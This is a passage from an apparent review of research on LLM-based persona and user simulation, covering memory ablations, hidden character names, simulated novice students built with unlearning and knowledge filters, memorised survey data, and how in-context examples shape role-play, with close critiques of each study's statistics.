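These percentages match 24, 23, 21 and 20 judgements out of 32, which is consistent with two raters per transcript. The full simulator therefore beat the ablated one by two judgements. With 32 judgements, each percentage has a margin of error of about 16 points. The raters also agreed no more than chance would predict, so they had no shared idea of what distinguishes a simulated user from a real one.

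Lv and colleagues do not specify which parts they removed from the ablated version, so the test provides little evidence about memory in particular. It does show that short excerpts from the full simulator are not obviously artificial.

### A record of what the agent has tried

An agent that acts on a website needs another kind of memory. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers of online shops on Shopify, an e-commerce platform. The agents visit two versions of a shop in a live browser, and the researchers compare how often the agents add something to the basket in each version. They use this to predict the result of an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a page to different customers.

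At every step, the prompt contains a log of the session so far, with the agent's reasoning, its actions, their outcomes and any errors. It also contains a profile of the shopper, which describes how sensitive to price they are, how thoroughly they browse and whether they care about luxury, performance or ethics. Castelo and colleagues derive these profiles from the browsing records of each shop's customers.

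They tested the system on 20 shops that had changed their design, with 600 agents per shop. The table shows how often agents reached their goal, how often they ran out of steps, and how well they predicted the change in real customers' behaviour. "Right direction" is the share of shops where agents' and customers' behaviour changed in the same direction. Guessing would be right half the time. "Correlation" compares the sizes of the changes.

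| Agents | Goal reached | Out of steps | Right direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90% | 10% | 69% | 0.64 |
| No session log | 45% | 55% | 55% | 0.29 |
| No shopper profile | 79% | 17% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Profiles from similar shops | 90% | 9% | 62% | 0.27 |

Without the log, agents revisited pages and repeated actions that had already failed. Castelo and colleagues found that, among agents that behaved differently in the two versions of a shop, 46% got stuck in a loop without the log, compared with 8.5% in the full system.

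### Lost competence and lost realism

The agents without a log predicted real customers badly because many of them never got as far as judging a product. An agent can't shop if it forgets each page on leaving it, so any agent would need the log for this task, with or without a persona. The poor predictions therefore reflect a loss of competence, and they don't show that session memory makes agents more human.

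The agents with profiles from similar shops provide a cleaner test of realism, because they reached their goals as often as the full system and differed mainly in whose habits and preferences they had. Failure to reach those goals therefore can't explain their weaker predictions. In the best run of each version, both predicted the right direction of change for 15 of the 20 shops, but the agents with the shop's own customer profiles tracked the size of the change much better.

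Twenty shops are too few to be sure of this. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.28 to 0.84, and the interval for 0.27 runs from about −0.20 to 0.64.

*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same company, used 50 shops with real A/B tests and gave the agents screenshots as well as the text of each page. The full system predicted the right direction 77% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55. Without session memory, it predicted the right direction 42% of the time, with a correlation of 0.00, and loops were again the main failure.

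The second ablation removed facts about the shopper. Agents told only what product to look for got the direction right in 51% of shops, with a correlation of −0.14. A third group, which also had a guide to deciding whether to buy but no profile, got it right in 44%. The 95% intervals for the three ablated versions all include 50%, while the interval for the full system runs from 66% to 87%. The ablations therefore clearly reduced accuracy, but these results don't establish how the ablated versions rank.

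This loss probably has more than one cause. In the smaller study, removing the profile also cut goal completion from 90% to 79%, so agents without a profile may shop less competently as well as less realistically. The full system's purchase guide also includes an instruction to put off buying unless a product clearly fits the shopper's profile. If Li and colleagues kept that instruction when they removed the profile, the agents had to judge products against a description they didn't have.

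Replacing the session log with a bare list of pages visited and actions attempted could separate the two kinds of loss. The list should prevent most loops without recording why the shopper liked or rejected anything, so any remaining drop in accuracy would be better evidence that remembering those reasons makes the agent more realistic.

### Which parts of a life history matter

*MemoryForge* generates memories of a whole life for the agent from a description such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York". The memories have three levels of detail, following a theory of how people organise memories of their own lives. The scientist has 8 summaries of life periods, such as her doctorate, 18 recurring events, such as a weekly video meeting where colleagues question her methods, and 3 specific episodes. In one episode, a journal accepts her paper after twenty months of work, and her manager immediately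 asks for the disclosure forms. When someone asks the agent a question, the system retrieves the most relevant memories.

In an ablation that removed each level in turn, 50 personas answered 2,500 questions, and model judges scored the answers from 1 to 5. Removing the specific episodes most harmed the agents' choice of action, way of speaking and explanations of their actions. The summaries of life periods mattered most for consistency with the persona, and recurring events mattered less overall. This is plausible, since an episode provides a concrete reason for an action, while a summary describes the person across situations. But judges may also reward concrete detail for its own sake.

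How much a life history helps depends heavily on the model that plays the role. The next table gives average scores from the main experiment, which used 200 personas. Each agent had the original short description, a backstory that a model had freely expanded from that description, or the retrieved memories.

| Role-playing model | Short description | Backstory | Retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|
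| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.54 | 4.62 | 4.71 |

Memories added 0.47 points for the first model and 0.17 for the second. Gemini with only a short description scored close to GPT-5.4 Mini with a full life history. The backstory produced a little under half of the gain for each model, so some of the benefit comes from having any extra biography, even without retrieval.

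About 85% of GPT-5.4 Mini's improvement came from one of the five qualities that make up the average. Its score for speaking like the persona rose from 2.27 to 4.26. Its score for consistency with the persona rose only from 4.32 to 4.55, and Gemini's from 4.79 to 4.84. In this test, the life history mainly changed how the agents talked. It had much less effect on whether they kept to their persona, perhaps because they already did so fairly well.

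*MemoryForge* tested the same two models as role-player and memory writer, in all four combinations. It reports that the choice of role-playing model accounts for 87.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of memory-writing model for 12.3%. These figures show that a life history works about equally well whichever of the two models wrote it. They don't measure how important memory is compared with the model, because every combination included memories.

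A further test simulated people who ask an assistant for help with tasks such as writing. When the simulated users were given memories, a judge model's accuracy at telling them from real users was within one percentage point of chance. With the original descriptions, accuracy was 5 points from chance for GPT-5.4 Mini and 11 for Gemini. The figures are consistent with a test of 102 judgements, so the difference between memories and descriptions for GPT-5.4 Mini is only about four judgements.

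One example from this test shows how hard disclosure is to judge. A real user asked for an invitation to a Groundhog Day party to celebrate surviving a fire, and named the coffee shop, the neighbourhood and the time. The agent with memories mentioned the party and the desired tone but no place or time, while the agent with the short description gave the date, time and place. *MemoryForge* praises the first agent for holding back details as real users do, although this user had given most of them immediately. Revealing less at first is therefore not always more realistic, which is also a reason to be cautious about *PersonaForge*'s ratio of message lengths.

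### Using facts without a cue

Stored facts help only if the model uses them when they are relevant. Many role-play tests describe the scene in the prompt, which hints at the facts to use. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) leaves this description out of its test. The model receives a character's profile and the last few lines of dialogue, drawn from 16 novels, and must write the next line. A judge model scores the result from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjust its scores to match human ratings.

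A way to test whether a model uses the relevant facts is to change the profile and keep the dialogue the same. One altered profile omits the facts about how the character behaves in particular situations, and another reverses them. The judge then compares the replies with those under the true profile. A model that ignored these facts would reply in much the same way each time.

With an ordinary written profile, Qwen3-8B averaged 8.42 on these measures, and Qwen3-0.6B, less than a tenth of its size, averaged 7.35. So even small models seem to use relevant facts without being prompted, though the ratings don't measure how often they miss one. Qwen3-8B had more trouble with questions about things its character could not know, such as later events in the novel. It was good at not giving away the answer (8.85 in English) but worse at responding appropriately, for instance by admitting uncertainty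 (6.63).

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the facts easier to use. They reorganised each profile into a summary, core traits and situations, with cues for when each situation applies. They also added instructions for choosing a situation, respecting the limits of the character's knowledge and replying in character.

With both changes, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 7.95 to 8.12. The improvement came mainly from sticking to the profile when the character's name was hidden (up 0.36) and from more coherent and natural replies (up 0.31). Wang and colleagues write that the gains were often largest in choosing facts and respecting limits, but for this model those two scores rose by only 0.02 and 0.01.

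On GLM-4-9B-Chat, instructions to consult its memory alone raised the score from 7.86 to 7.87, while reorganising the profile alone raised it to 8.04. Both changes together raised it to 8.06. All these results come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. The test also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether an agent would still use a fact after fifty messages, when much of its prompt consists of its own earlier words.

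### Human history and self-generated history

In a long simulation, each thing an agent says becomes part of what it remembers. To study this, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected 697 four-person discussions among 2,788 Americans on 107 divisive topics. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement privately, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then met the other three people in their group one at a time. In each round they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes, and after the last round they rated the statement again. Because everyone in a group met everyone else exactly once, the researchers know what each person had read before writing each message.

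They built an agent for each participant, gave it that person's demographics, initial opinion, reasons and first post, and ran the agents in two ways. In the first, the agent writes each next message, but what the person actually wrote replaces it in the following prompt, so the conversation history always comes from the real discussion. In the second, the agents talk to each other and write everything after the first posts.

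Both versions use the same stored facts about the person, so comparing them shows how much realism agents lose when the history contains their own earlier output instead of human responses. Chuang and colleagues treat the version with human history as an easier, best-case baseline and the version with self-generated history as the main test.

An invented example shows why self-generated history is harder. Four people hold opinions of 1, 2, 5 and 6 and never change their minds, but the agent simulating each person moves a fifth of the way towards its partner's opinion in every conversation. The pairs are 1 with 2 and 5 with 6 in the first round, 1 with 5 and 2 with 6 in the second, and 1 with 6 and 2 with 5 in the third. With human history, every prediction starts from the person's true opinion, so the agents' final opinions range from 2 to 5. With self-generated history, the shifts from all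 three rounds accumulate, and the final opinions range from 2.6 to 4.4. The agents make the same error in both set-ups, but the real replies in the human history correct it after each round.

Chuang and colleagues found that groups of agents without further training converged more strongly than the human groups did, and that agents were too sensitive to their partners' opinions. Xu and colleagues found a related problem in their simulated pupils, which broke their profiles more often when the prompt included their own earlier conversation. A test that supplies real history at every turn can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be in a simulation that runs on its own.

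Chuang and colleagues then trained three small models to predict participants' real messages from the history that preceded them. The training reduced the excess convergence and brought the agents' expressed stances closer to people's, even for new groups and topics. Agents still changed their opinions differently from people. Because the training changed the models but not the kind of information in their memory, at least part of the convergence came from how the models responded to that information before training.

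## What the model already knows about the role

Deleting text from a prompt can change which pretrained knowledge the model uses, but it can't remove that knowledge. Researchers therefore hide the character's name, or invent a character that isn't in the model's training data, to help measure how much the agent relies on pretrained knowledge. To make an agent more ignorant, for instance when it plays a student, they tell it what it isn't supposed to know or retrain the model until it fails at the task.

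### Hiding the name

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the characters' names in two benchmarks with a marker for an anonymous character, then put the real names back into the answers before scoring them. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, has 8,032 questions for 77 characters, and a trained scoring model rates each answer from 1 to 5. RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts, and GPT-4o mini picks the better of two answers.

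The table shows the average CharacterEval scores for consistency with the character.

| Model | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.329 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and it was less than a tenth of a point. Gemini's drop came almost entirely from one of the five measures in the average, the score for avoiding made-up knowledge, which fell from 3.68 to 3.25. Llama did not get worse.

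On RoleAgentBench, the judge preferred agents' answers when the agents knew the character's name. But the judge's instructions also include a criterion for knowledge and memories related to the role, "the richer, the better". An agent that recalls the books will do well on this criterion whether or not it is good at playing a character from a description.

A small drop may mean that the profile already contained most of what the agent needed, or that the model could still identify the character. Peng and Chen acknowledge that other characters' names, nicknames and distinctive traits can reveal who the character is. In one of their examples, the question to Draco Malfoy also mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor.

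The name may matter little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one in 10,000 of the profiles a model might receive describes Harry Potter, and a lightning-shaped scar, a pet owl and a school for wizards are each 100 times as common in his profile as in others. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds that the profile is his by a million, from about 10,000 to 1 against to 100 to 1 in favour.

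The marker may also hurt performance by making the prompt read oddly, which an ordinary invented name would avoid. The measured drop is therefore only a rough estimate of how much an agent relies on what the model has read about the character.

Peng and Chen then added a four-letter Myers–Briggs personality type to the anonymous profiles. They tested types from three sources: a questionnaire that the agent filled in as the character, an interview with the agent, and fans' votes on a website. On the 43 CharacterEval characters that fans had classified, GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.975 with the questionnaire, 2.960 with the interview and 2.875 with the fans' votes. Gemini's score rose by at most 0.035 points, and Llama's fell by about 0.01.

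GPT-4o gained more from the added personality types than it lost when the names were hidden, but this doesn't show that personality types restored the missing knowledge. The two experiments covered different sets of characters, and neither tested a prompt with both a name and a personality type, which might have scored higher. The questionnaire added no outside information, since the agent filled it in from the same anonymous profile. GPT-4o may instead do better when the prompt spells out what the profile implies.

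A high score on a famous character is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would play a character who isn't in its training data. Subtracting a tenth of a point wouldn't correct for this, because the drop varies between models and measures.

### Famous and invented characters

A model cannot recognise an invented character from its training. In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 famous characters with 102 invented ones. They distinguish a character's "parametric identity", what the model learned about the character in training, from its "attributive identity", the traits and values that define it. Every profile had the same 38 fields, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in from fan wikis for the famous characters and from newly generated stories for the invented ones.

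The researchers used two benchmarks. In PersonaGym, the agent answers one question at a time, and GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5. In CoSER, three characters hold an 18-turn conversation, which GPT-4o scores out of 100.

| Model | Single questions: famous | Single questions: invented | Conversation: famous | Conversation: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.55 | 4.43 | 37.33 | 38.12 |
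| Qwen3 235B | 4.63 | 4.45 | 39.11 | 39.91 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 4.55 | 4.48 | 13.99 | 23.45 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 4.52 | 4.47 | 34.65 | 37.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.59 | 4.54 | 51.20 | 51.27 |

On single questions, every model did slightly but significantly better with famous characters than with invented ones. In conversation, famous characters had no advantage, and the two GPT-oss models did significantly better with the invented ones. GPT-oss 120B wrote the stories behind the invented characters, so those characters may have suited the GPT-oss models unusually well.

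The famous characters' lead on single questions may not come only from fame. GPT-4o classified 56% of them as morally positive, compared with 44% of the invented characters, and positive characters tend to score higher. With GPT-oss 120B, positive characters scored 0.30 points higher than negative ones, so the difference of 12 percentage points in the share of positive characters could account for about 0.04 of the 0.05-point lead. By the same calculation, the difference accounts for only about 0.01 of the 0.18-point lead with Qwen3 235B, so fame probably does matter for that model.

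PersonaGym and CoSER also differ in much more than length, so Jun and colleagues ran CoSER conversations of 6, 12, 18 and 24 turns on three of the models. As the conversations got longer, the famous characters' scores fell, while those of the invented characters held steady or rose. In a later version of the study, human raters also found little difference between known and unknown characters. When Mistral Small played the characters, the raters gave known ones 3.47 and unknown ones 3.53.

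It's less clear why the advantage disappears. Jun and colleagues suggest that as the conversation grows, the model relies on it instead of on what it knows about the character. They then measured attention in Qwen3 8B, meaning how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, adjusted for length. Between 6 and 24 turns, attention to the earlier conversation fell by half for both groups, while attention to the text the model was generating rose by the same amount in each. They interpret this as a shift towards pretrained knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of their first explanation.

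### Immoral characters and cautious models

Some attributes in the profile affected performance more consistently than fame did. On single questions, all five models scored significantly lower when playing characters with negative morality, a negative worldview or a negative way of handling close relationships and conflict. In conversation, scores fell as the number of characters with negative morality rose.

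Jun and colleagues go too far in concluding that general personality traits matter little. Low conscientiousness also lowered all five models' scores on single questions, and low agreeableness lowered the scores of four. The researchers left both traits out of the conversation test for that reason, so it included only the personality traits that had already seemed harmless.

Safety training is a likely cause of the trouble with immoral characters, since it trains models to be agreeable and avoid harmful content. The later version of the study also tested counterfactual profiles, which reverse the character's morality. With Qwen3 235B, the reversal lowered the moral characters' conversation scores from 38.06 to 15.89, far below the 29.66 of characters who were originally immoral. Some of that drop may therefore come from profiles that no longer make sense as a whole, or that contradict the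 model's stored knowledge of a famous hero.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar caution in stories that were new to the models. They took 20 short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, stopped each partway, and let agents play out the rest. At every important decision, they recorded what the model did without the persona, with only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale, with yielding at one end and transgression, such as force or deception, at the other.

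The analysis covered 2,824 decisions by characters who could still answer interview questions in line with their persona. In about 75% of these decisions, the action the model chose without the persona was already within the range the persona supports. Adding the persona shifted the model to a different action that fit the persona in only 7% to 18% of decisions, depending on the model. When the persona called for crossing a line, the agent did something milder 20% of the time. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this in every interview. But when her persona called for force, she backed down, just as the model did without the persona.

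These figures probably understate the effect of personas, because the scale is so coarse that two quite different actions can fall on the same step. More than half of the decisions called for the middle step, pressing on without open opposition.

The agents' stories also tended to stall. Only 7 of 240 ended with a goal achieved, while the human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of 40. Stories that GPT-5.5 played without personas tended to stall too, so the personas didn't cause it. The same model decided the consequences of actions in every story and may have contributed. An unfamiliar character therefore prevents the model from recalling the plot but doesn't change its habits.

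### Why simulated novices drift towards expert answers

To simulate a novice, a model has to avoid using much of what it knows. Telling it to act like a beginner makes mistakes more likely, but its training included many correct solutions, and its training as an assistant rewarded correct answers. Both kinds of training favour the correct next step throughout the conversation.

Tutoring can make this worse. A real beginner may only half understand a hint, but the model was trained on similar hints followed by full solutions, so it may produce the whole method at once. Each correct step then stays in the conversation and makes another more likely. This could help explain why Xu and colleagues' simulated pupils departed from their profiles more often when the prompt included the earlier conversation.

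Agents also have this knowledge whatever the profile contains. In *Know Thyself*, Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025) tested persona agents on facts about air travel, gym gear and video games. The worst combination of model and prompting method scored not far below the best. This knowledge is useful in a customer-service agent, but it is a problem for someone who wants to simulate a first-time flyer, who should know less about air travel.

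In *Agent4Edu*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the student's details from the prompt. They simulated 500 Chinese high-school students, using 18,045 of the students' answers to maths and physics exercises. Each agent has a profile of the student's ability and study habits, and a memory of past answers. For a new exercise, the agent picks the topic from three options, works out an answer and predicts whether the student would get it right.

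In Agent4Edu, removing the profile or the memory made GPT-3.5 worse at predicting the students' results but hardly affected how well it identified topics. The paper attributes the second result to the model's own knowledge, which was enough to understand the exercises. The profile and memory therefore help to describe the student, but the agent's knowledge of physics does not depend on them.

The full system predicted 66.7% of results correctly, slightly more than the best conventional model, at 65.7%. This sounds better than it is. Its F1 score, which measures how well the predicted correct answers match the real ones, was 79.8%. If the accuracy $A$ and the F1 score cover the same set of answers, they determine two other quantities:

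$$TP=\frac{F_1(1-A)}{2(1-F_1)}=\frac{0.7984\times 0.333}{2\times 0.2016}\approx 0.659$$

$$TN=A-TP=0.667-0.659\approx 0.008$$

Here $TP$ is the share of cases in which the agent correctly predicted a right answer, and $TN$ is the share in which it correctly predicted a mistake. The agents therefore correctly predicted a mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with about 11% for the best conventional model by the same calculation. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to show where students struggle.

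### Filtering what the student may know

A designer can instead specify what the student has and hasn't learned. In EducaSim, Mohne and colleagues divide course transcripts into short passages, rate the student's engagement with each as low, medium or high, and add text stating what the student does and doesn't know from it. One student might have followed the lecture on loops closely but missed most of the one on functions. To check whether the student could reasonably answer a question, the system retrieves the relevant passages.

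This should reduce drift, because the model decides whether the student will fail before it starts to write. But to decide, the same knowledgeable model has to estimate what a distracted beginner would remember from a lecture. Mohne and colleagues did not test the agents without this check or compare their mistakes with those of real beginners. Their evidence is mainly teachers' comments, which were positive but mostly about how quiet the simulated class was. One teacher wrote that the simulation resembled last year's class but that this year's class was much livelier.

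Kang and colleagues are exploring a probabilistic filter for a base model's replies. Base models can reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. In the proposal, a supervisor model estimates how likely it is that someone with the student's background would know a given fact or method. It accepts the base model's reply with that probability, and otherwise requests a new reply that doesn't use that fact or method.

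If 30% of first-year students know logarithms, for example, the supervisor would accept 30% of the answers that use them. This gives the right proportion across many students. But if the supervisor makes a new random choice on every turn, the same student could know logarithms in one reply and not in the next. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to choose once for each student and store the result.

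### Unlearning and relearning

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, by Song, Guo and Lin, changes the model itself. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 topics in Python programming. They chose to remove the model's knowledge of the 16 most common topics. They used half of the questions on these topics for unlearning and 40% for testing. The other 10% and the questions on the remaining six topics helped the model keep the rest of its knowledge.

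For each question in the unlearning set, the researchers replaced the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards those. The model therefore unlearns the right answer and also becomes more likely to give wrong ones. This makes the method better for simulating a student with misconceptions than one who has never encountered the topic and would have to guess or ask for help.

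The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Unlearning with 10% of the questions on the target topics lowered its accuracy to about 75%, and unlearning with 40% or more lowered it to below 50%. Designers can therefore adjust how much the student gets wrong, at least on this kind of test. But all the test questions came from the 16 target topics, so the scores don't measure whether the model could still handle the other six topics.

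Song and colleagues then retrained the model in two ways. One used the original questions and answers, and the other used explanations from a more capable model, DeepSeek V3.2, acting as a coach. Both methods restored only part of the lost accuracy, though coaching worked better. The remaining shortfall was larger when the model had unlearned more.

In one example, the student had to explain why a Python programmer would link a new error message to the original one. It first answered that this hides the original error from attackers. After coaching, it explained that the link keeps both errors visible and makes the code easier to debug. The student may only have memorised the better answer, because it had already been trained on feedback about the same question. DeepSeek also rewrote the student's replies to improve their grammar and tone, and could have corrected some of their content.

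Song and colleagues' main experiment compared the unlearned model with the original model, not with the original prompted to act as a novice. They leave that comparison to future work, although their abstract reports that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting alone. They also did not compare the agents with human beginners. The study shows that unlearning can make a model less accurate on chosen topics, which is necessary but not sufficient for a realistic novice.

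Filters are easier to use. EducaSim can change a student's knowledge by editing text, and it works with any course that has written material. Unlearning requires suitable questions and a separately trained model for each level of knowledge. After unlearning, however, a hint from the tutor shouldn't bring back an answer the model has lost, though it might if training has only made that answer less likely. A fair test would give each system the same students' past work and check how well it predicts their next mistakes, including which wrong answer they choose.

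### Published surveys and experiments

Training data can also make agents look more realistic than they are. Large surveys publish their results, often broken down by age, sex and party. If those tables were in the training data, a persona such as "a Republican woman over 65" may lead the model to recall the matching row. The agents' answers would then match those of real respondents even if the model couldn't predict that group's views on a new question.

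Ablations can be misleading in this case. If the model has memorized the overall result, removing the persona may hardly change the score, and a researcher could conclude that personas don't matter. If it has memorized the results for each group, the persona will seem to help a lot.

Experiments have a similar problem, because a model may recognise the design of a well-known study and reproduce the published effect. Li, Li and colleagues took all their tests of security and privacy attitudes from published studies, so some of the models may have been trained on the findings. Individuals' answers are harder to recall. A model could reproduce those of one of Park and colleagues' participants from memory only if it had been trained on that person's answers, though it could still have learned which answers are most common.

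Memorized survey results are useful to someone who only wants to know what an old survey found, but they make a model's score a poor guide to its accuracy on new questions. Suppose a model's training data included the results for 60% of a test's questions, and it scores a total variation distance of 0.05 on those and 0.25 on the rest. Its average is 0.13, but someone with a new question should expect an error of about 0.25.

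The usual remedy is to test agents on data that people produced after the model's training ended. A recent date is not enough, because researchers often don't know exactly when training ended, and a new survey may repeat old questions. Opinion on many issues changes slowly, so a model can score well on this year's survey by reproducing last year's results. New questions, or old ones on which opinion has recently shifted, are a harder test. For experiments, a researcher can change the design so that the well-known result no longer applies.

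Testing directly what the model remembers also helps. Zhang and colleagues used only stories that none of their six models could continue, and in which none of the models could identify the disguised names. A survey researcher could ask the model for the published percentages before running any agents. Correct answers would be a clear warning that the model has seen the survey, though it may have seen the survey even if it can't recall them.

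Tests on new data can also underrate the agents, because real respondents have followed the news since the model's training ended. Kirk and colleagues found that only their real users brought up these recent events. A poor score may therefore reflect a lack of recent knowledge rather than poor role-play. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding a short summary of relevant events to the prompt, as long as it doesn't include the survey results.

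## What demonstrations add

The two transcripts in the first-year student's prompt can change how she talks without changing the model's parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The transcripts are part of the prompt, so they affect her reply the same way the tutor's question does. If the designer deletes them, their direct effect ends, though some influence may persist through her earlier replies.

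### How a model uses examples

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, treat examples as evidence. As in Kang and colleagues' average over possible speakers, the model has learned many patterns and how common each one is. Examples in the prompt then make some of these patterns more likely than others. In simplified notation:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_m w_m(D)\,P_m(y\mid x,D),\qquad w_m(D)=\frac{w_m\,P_m(D)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(D)}$$

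Here $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the new situation and $y$ is a possible response. Each $m$ is a group of similar patterns, $w_m$ is its weight before the examples, and $P_m(D)$ is how probable the examples are under it. Groups that fit the examples better gain more weight.

Suppose a prompt describes the character only as a "first-year student", and the model has learned two kinds of first-year student. It gives 90% of the weight to calm students who explain their working and 10% to anxious ones who guess and apologise. If a transcript of an anxious guess is five times as likely to come from an anxious student as from a calm one, one such transcript raises the weight on anxious students to 36%, two raise it to 74%, and three to 93%. The transcripts only make the model use what it had already learned about how anxious students talk.

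Examples also have a slower effect. They shift each group of patterns towards themselves, so $P_m(y\mid x,D)$ depends on $D$ too. The model can learn something new from many examples, but with only a few, the change in weights usually has the larger effect and the model retrieves something it already knows. A student who rounds every answer up to the next quarter probably matches no common pattern, so two transcripts may be too few to teach the model her habit.

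A few examples can also lead a model to retrieve the wrong pattern. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the colour of bananas. They wanted a translation, but the model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

Their proofs concern an ideal predictor trained on simple linear problems, and a real language model can only approximate that predictor. The formula also describes the result of the computation, not how the network performs it. Other researchers have shown that a single attention layer can carry out gradient descent, the usual training method, on the examples in its prompt.

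### Examples with the wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that language models hardly use the answers in their examples. The researchers tested six models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

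Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Swapping the example texts for unrelated ones typically lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model the range of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

Lin and Lee showed that this conclusion depended on the number of examples. With more than the 32 examples used in earlier tests, random labels began to raise several models' error rates. They also gave GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition and counted how often it gave the ordinary sum and how often the altered one.

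| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 25% | 64% | 66% | 51% | 21% | 15% |
| Altered sum | 0% | 2% | 4% | 40% | 76% | 83% |

The first two examples mostly helped the model identify the task as addition, although both gave answers that were wrong under ordinary addition. By the eighth example, the model usually followed the altered rule.

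The 2022 finding may also apply poorly to role-play. A model can already recognize positive reviews without examples, so wrong labels need not change its answers. Its training doesn't cover how a private individual responds to criticism, and the examples may be the only source of that information. Pairing that person's responses with the wrong situations would probably do more harm than mislabeling reviews.

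Examples of other people's behaviour can be enough to show a model the conventions of a setting. In *Simulating User Agents for Embodied Conversational-AI*, Philipov, Dongre and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a person directing a household robot. At each step, it predicted whether the real user spoke and what kind of thing they said, such as an instruction or a confirmation. Adding five examples from other sessions raised the F1 score for when to speak only from 42.0% to 43.4%, but raised the score for what kind of thing to say from 35.2% to 51.1%. The prompt without examples already defined each kind of utterance, so the examples probably showed how people use them in practice. The score for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 10.7% to 12.4%.

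### How to speak

An example can teach an agent how to speak, what a particular person would do, or how a group's answers are distributed. Speech is the easiest to see in the output. Scarlatos and colleagues found that one retrieved dialogue brought a simulated student's language slightly closer to the real student's.

In *RAGs to Riches*, Rupprecht, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to choose examples with as much influence as possible. They reasoned that a model gains little from text it has already read, so they transcribed recent speeches and interviews they assumed were not in its training data. They labelled each line with an emotion, sorted catchphrases by when to use them, and left out the interviewers' questions. Llama 3.1 8B then played Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Ellen DeGeneres and Elon Musk in 453 interactions. They compared their prompt with a conventional set of examples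 and with no examples.

They measured the influence of the examples with two scores:

$$\mathrm{IOO}=\frac{|R\cap O|}{|O|},\qquad \mathrm{IOR}=\frac{|R\cap O|}{|R|}$$

$R$ is the set of tokens in the character's example lines, and $O$ is the set in the agent's output. Both sets exclude punctuation and very common words. The first score is the share of $O$ that is also in $R$, and the second is the share of $R$ that is also in $O$. If the examples contain 50 different tokens, the output contains 20, and 5 appear in both, the scores are 25% and 10%. If the output had 20 more tokens, none of them in the examples, the first score would halve and the second would not change.

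Half of the interactions with hostile users were about the character, and the rest were requests for things such as translation, debugging or the agent's hidden prompt. In this test, 12.4% of the output tokens came from the new examples, compared with 9.3% for conventional ones. Rupprecht and colleagues correctly describe this as about 35% more, but the difference is only three percentage points. The longest run of text that the output shared with the new examples was slightly shorter than with conventional ones, so the agents reused more words but not longer passages.

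Rupprecht and colleagues count higher overlap as success because they theorize that more informative examples should leave more traces in the output. But an agent can score highly by repeating catchphrases in the wrong places. In the Trump role-play, the new examples raised the first score from 7.5% to 20.6%. One judge model gave the agent with the new examples 96 votes and the agent with no examples 94, while the other gave them 344 and 352, respectively.

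Across the ordinary role-play tests, which included debates and job interviews, the new prompt received the fewest votes from both judges.

| Judge | New examples | Conventional examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 511 | 566 | 599 |
| Qwen | 1,674 | 2,062 | 2,106 |

The new prompt did better with hostile users, where the judges had to tell human-written replies from machine-written ones. Summed across question types, the GPT judge's votes were 595 for the new examples, 165 for conventional examples and 191 for no examples. The published total for no examples is 546, which doesn't match the paper's own breakdown. The Qwen judge's votes were almost evenly split.

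Even the GPT judge's preference may not come from the transcribed speech, because the new prompt also contains invented lines. In one of them, Trump explains that he can't program or translate, which shows the agent how to handle the same requests in the test. Some of the examples were also already familiar to the model, such as "Sleepy Joe" and "fake news" in the Trump prompt. Five celebrities are a poor test of learning a way of speaking from examples, because the model can imitate them without any.

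### What one person would do

When an agent plays a private individual, the natural examples are that person's own past messages. A long chat history works as both background memory and a set of demonstrations.

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) collected such histories from ten young Americans. Each chatted with two partners for up to 21 days, and most conversations exceeded 16,000 words. A model then received the conversation so far and wrote one person's next message. The researchers compared it with the real message in wording, meaning and several features of style, such as whether it expressed empathy or asked a follow-up question.

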